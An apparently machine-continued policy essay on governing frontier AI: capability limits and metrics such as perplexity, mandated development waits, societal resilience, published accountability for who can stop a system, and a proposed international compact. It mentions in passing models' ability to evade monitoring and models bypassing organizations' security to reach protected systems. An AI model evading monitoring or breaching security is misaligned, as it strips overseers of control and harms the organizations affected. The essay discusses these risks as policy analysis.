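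This approach is appealing because it ties permission to evidence that can exist at the time. A developer has to prove that its safeguards are good enough for the next step, not that all future models will be safe. Shared limits would also help a cautious company that fears losing to its competitors. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes a joint statement in which leading developers made the same point, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

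However, Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, argues that this amounts to having no limits. The best reply is that a government could supply the missing parts. Lehane wrote in September that industry standards should complement, not replace, mandatory federal rules.

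A law would still need something to measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. For each piece of text, the model assigns a probability p to what came next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gave every correct continuation a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

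Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it has three weaknesses as a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Developers can change a model's measured loss by adjusting how they train or test it. And a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

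Kaplan gives examples from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A cap set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies' loss figures also can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own code. A regulator could fix that by testing every model on the same unpublished text, but it would still need the other measures to detect gains from reinforcement learning.

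Amodei favours a law that would also limit the speed of development by making developers wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, calls the voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough. If the dangerous point were six Claude generations away, the 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks in total. The legally required version would add roughly 12 to 18 months, enough time for a regulator to run serious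 tests if it had the staff.

Limits of this kind would make monitoring the first priority, because the first limit depends on it. They also assume that safeguards working at one level of capability is some evidence about how they will work at the next. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly has warned that preventing a critical incident now gives no assurance of controlling more capable systems. If safeguards repeatedly worked at one limit and failed just above it, the case for raising limits step by step would no longer hold. Smaller steps would reduce that danger but require the regulator to make more decisions.

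### Resilience outside the laboratories

Controlling the leading developers may achieve little if similar models are soon available elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence and must become central.

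A resilient society would be harder to attack with any model. For example, OpenAI has endorsed a California bill that would require DNA synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. Screening could stop an order for a dangerous virus whether the customer had used a licensed model, a stolen one or a textbook. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to this approach, since the company began its clean-up before it knew who had attacked it.

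Kapoor and colleagues also believe that people and organizations change more slowly than AI does, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe. On this view, a state should spend much of its effort on reforming its own institutions. The argument extends Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

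But slow organizations delay the benefits of AI more reliably than they delay attacks. A hospital must retrain its staff before it can use a new system well, whereas an attacker doesn't need the hospital's cooperation. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI may also be slow to repair its defences. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but oppose preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. Their best reply is that they want several defences at once, and that a failure inside a laboratory does less damage when the likely victims have prepared.

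A state that took this advice would first improve incident reporting. Reports would have to reach the regulator and also the hospitals, power companies and software firms that need to protect themselves. Lehane, for example, supports requiring developers to promptly notify any organization whose security their models had bypassed to reach protected systems or confidential information.

Evidence that AI could quickly automate its own development would count against relying on slow institutional change. In September Lehane wrote that AI agents could already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, though fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening. This is consistent with the view of Kapoor and colleagues, who see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that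 frontier agents wrote. If reviewers began accepting such papers, or if a sudden attack overwhelmed well-prepared institutions, direct control of models would look much more urgent.

### Starting without a new law

Legislation takes time, and a developer can make some changes next week. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, ask every developer to answer three questions publicly:

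- Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

On one view, control means that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to make a difference, and that they are accountable if they fail to act. A company's account of how it keeps control should therefore include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a way of stopping the system that the company has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has tested the stop, the company should admit it.

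The company would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If building took six weeks and checking took ten, everyone could see that the checkers would fall further behind with each new version.

Publication is the first of three stages. In the second, a contract would give an outside supervisor the authority to stop a system. In the third, legislation would make these arrangements permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a developer would lose little by being the first to publish, because it would reveal how it makes decisions but not what its models can do, and it would not have to slow down.

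They looked at fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This shows that such rules can grow into something larger, but not how often they do, since voluntary rules that died out are much less likely to appear in the collection. Some important protections began differently. Congress, for example, imposed drug approval on American companies after a disaster.

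Voluntary measures can also become an excuse for not legislating. Congress has not passed a frontier-model law since the leading American developers signed their voluntary accord in September. Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate this problem by describing the contract and the law in advance, so that nobody mistakes publication for the whole solution. A company that had published its arrangements also could not later claim that nobody knew about them.

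That is a good argument for starting voluntarily where there is no law, but not for making legislators wait. The EU and California already have statutes, and the AI Office could ask developers much the same questions in its next requests for information.

This approach would first strengthen the power to correct, because it starts by identifying someone who can stop a system. Its proponents think the most revealing figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. If developers published their answers for two years while incidents continued and that number stayed near zero, the voluntary stage would have failed.

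### The Manchester Compact

National rules cannot reach a model that a developer trains and runs abroad, so Britain wants governments to agree on common principles. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). G20 agreements are not legally binding and the group has no inspectors, so national regulators would have to ensure that people could stop systems developed on their territory, that developers disclosed serious incidents, and that independent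 testers checked developers' claims. Reporting is probably the easiest place to start, because governments can share warnings without agreeing on how fast AI should develop. The United States has already taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, as Amodei notes. The compact would add little if governments still learned of foreign incidents from company blogs. Inspection would be harder, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors at missile sites in 1987.
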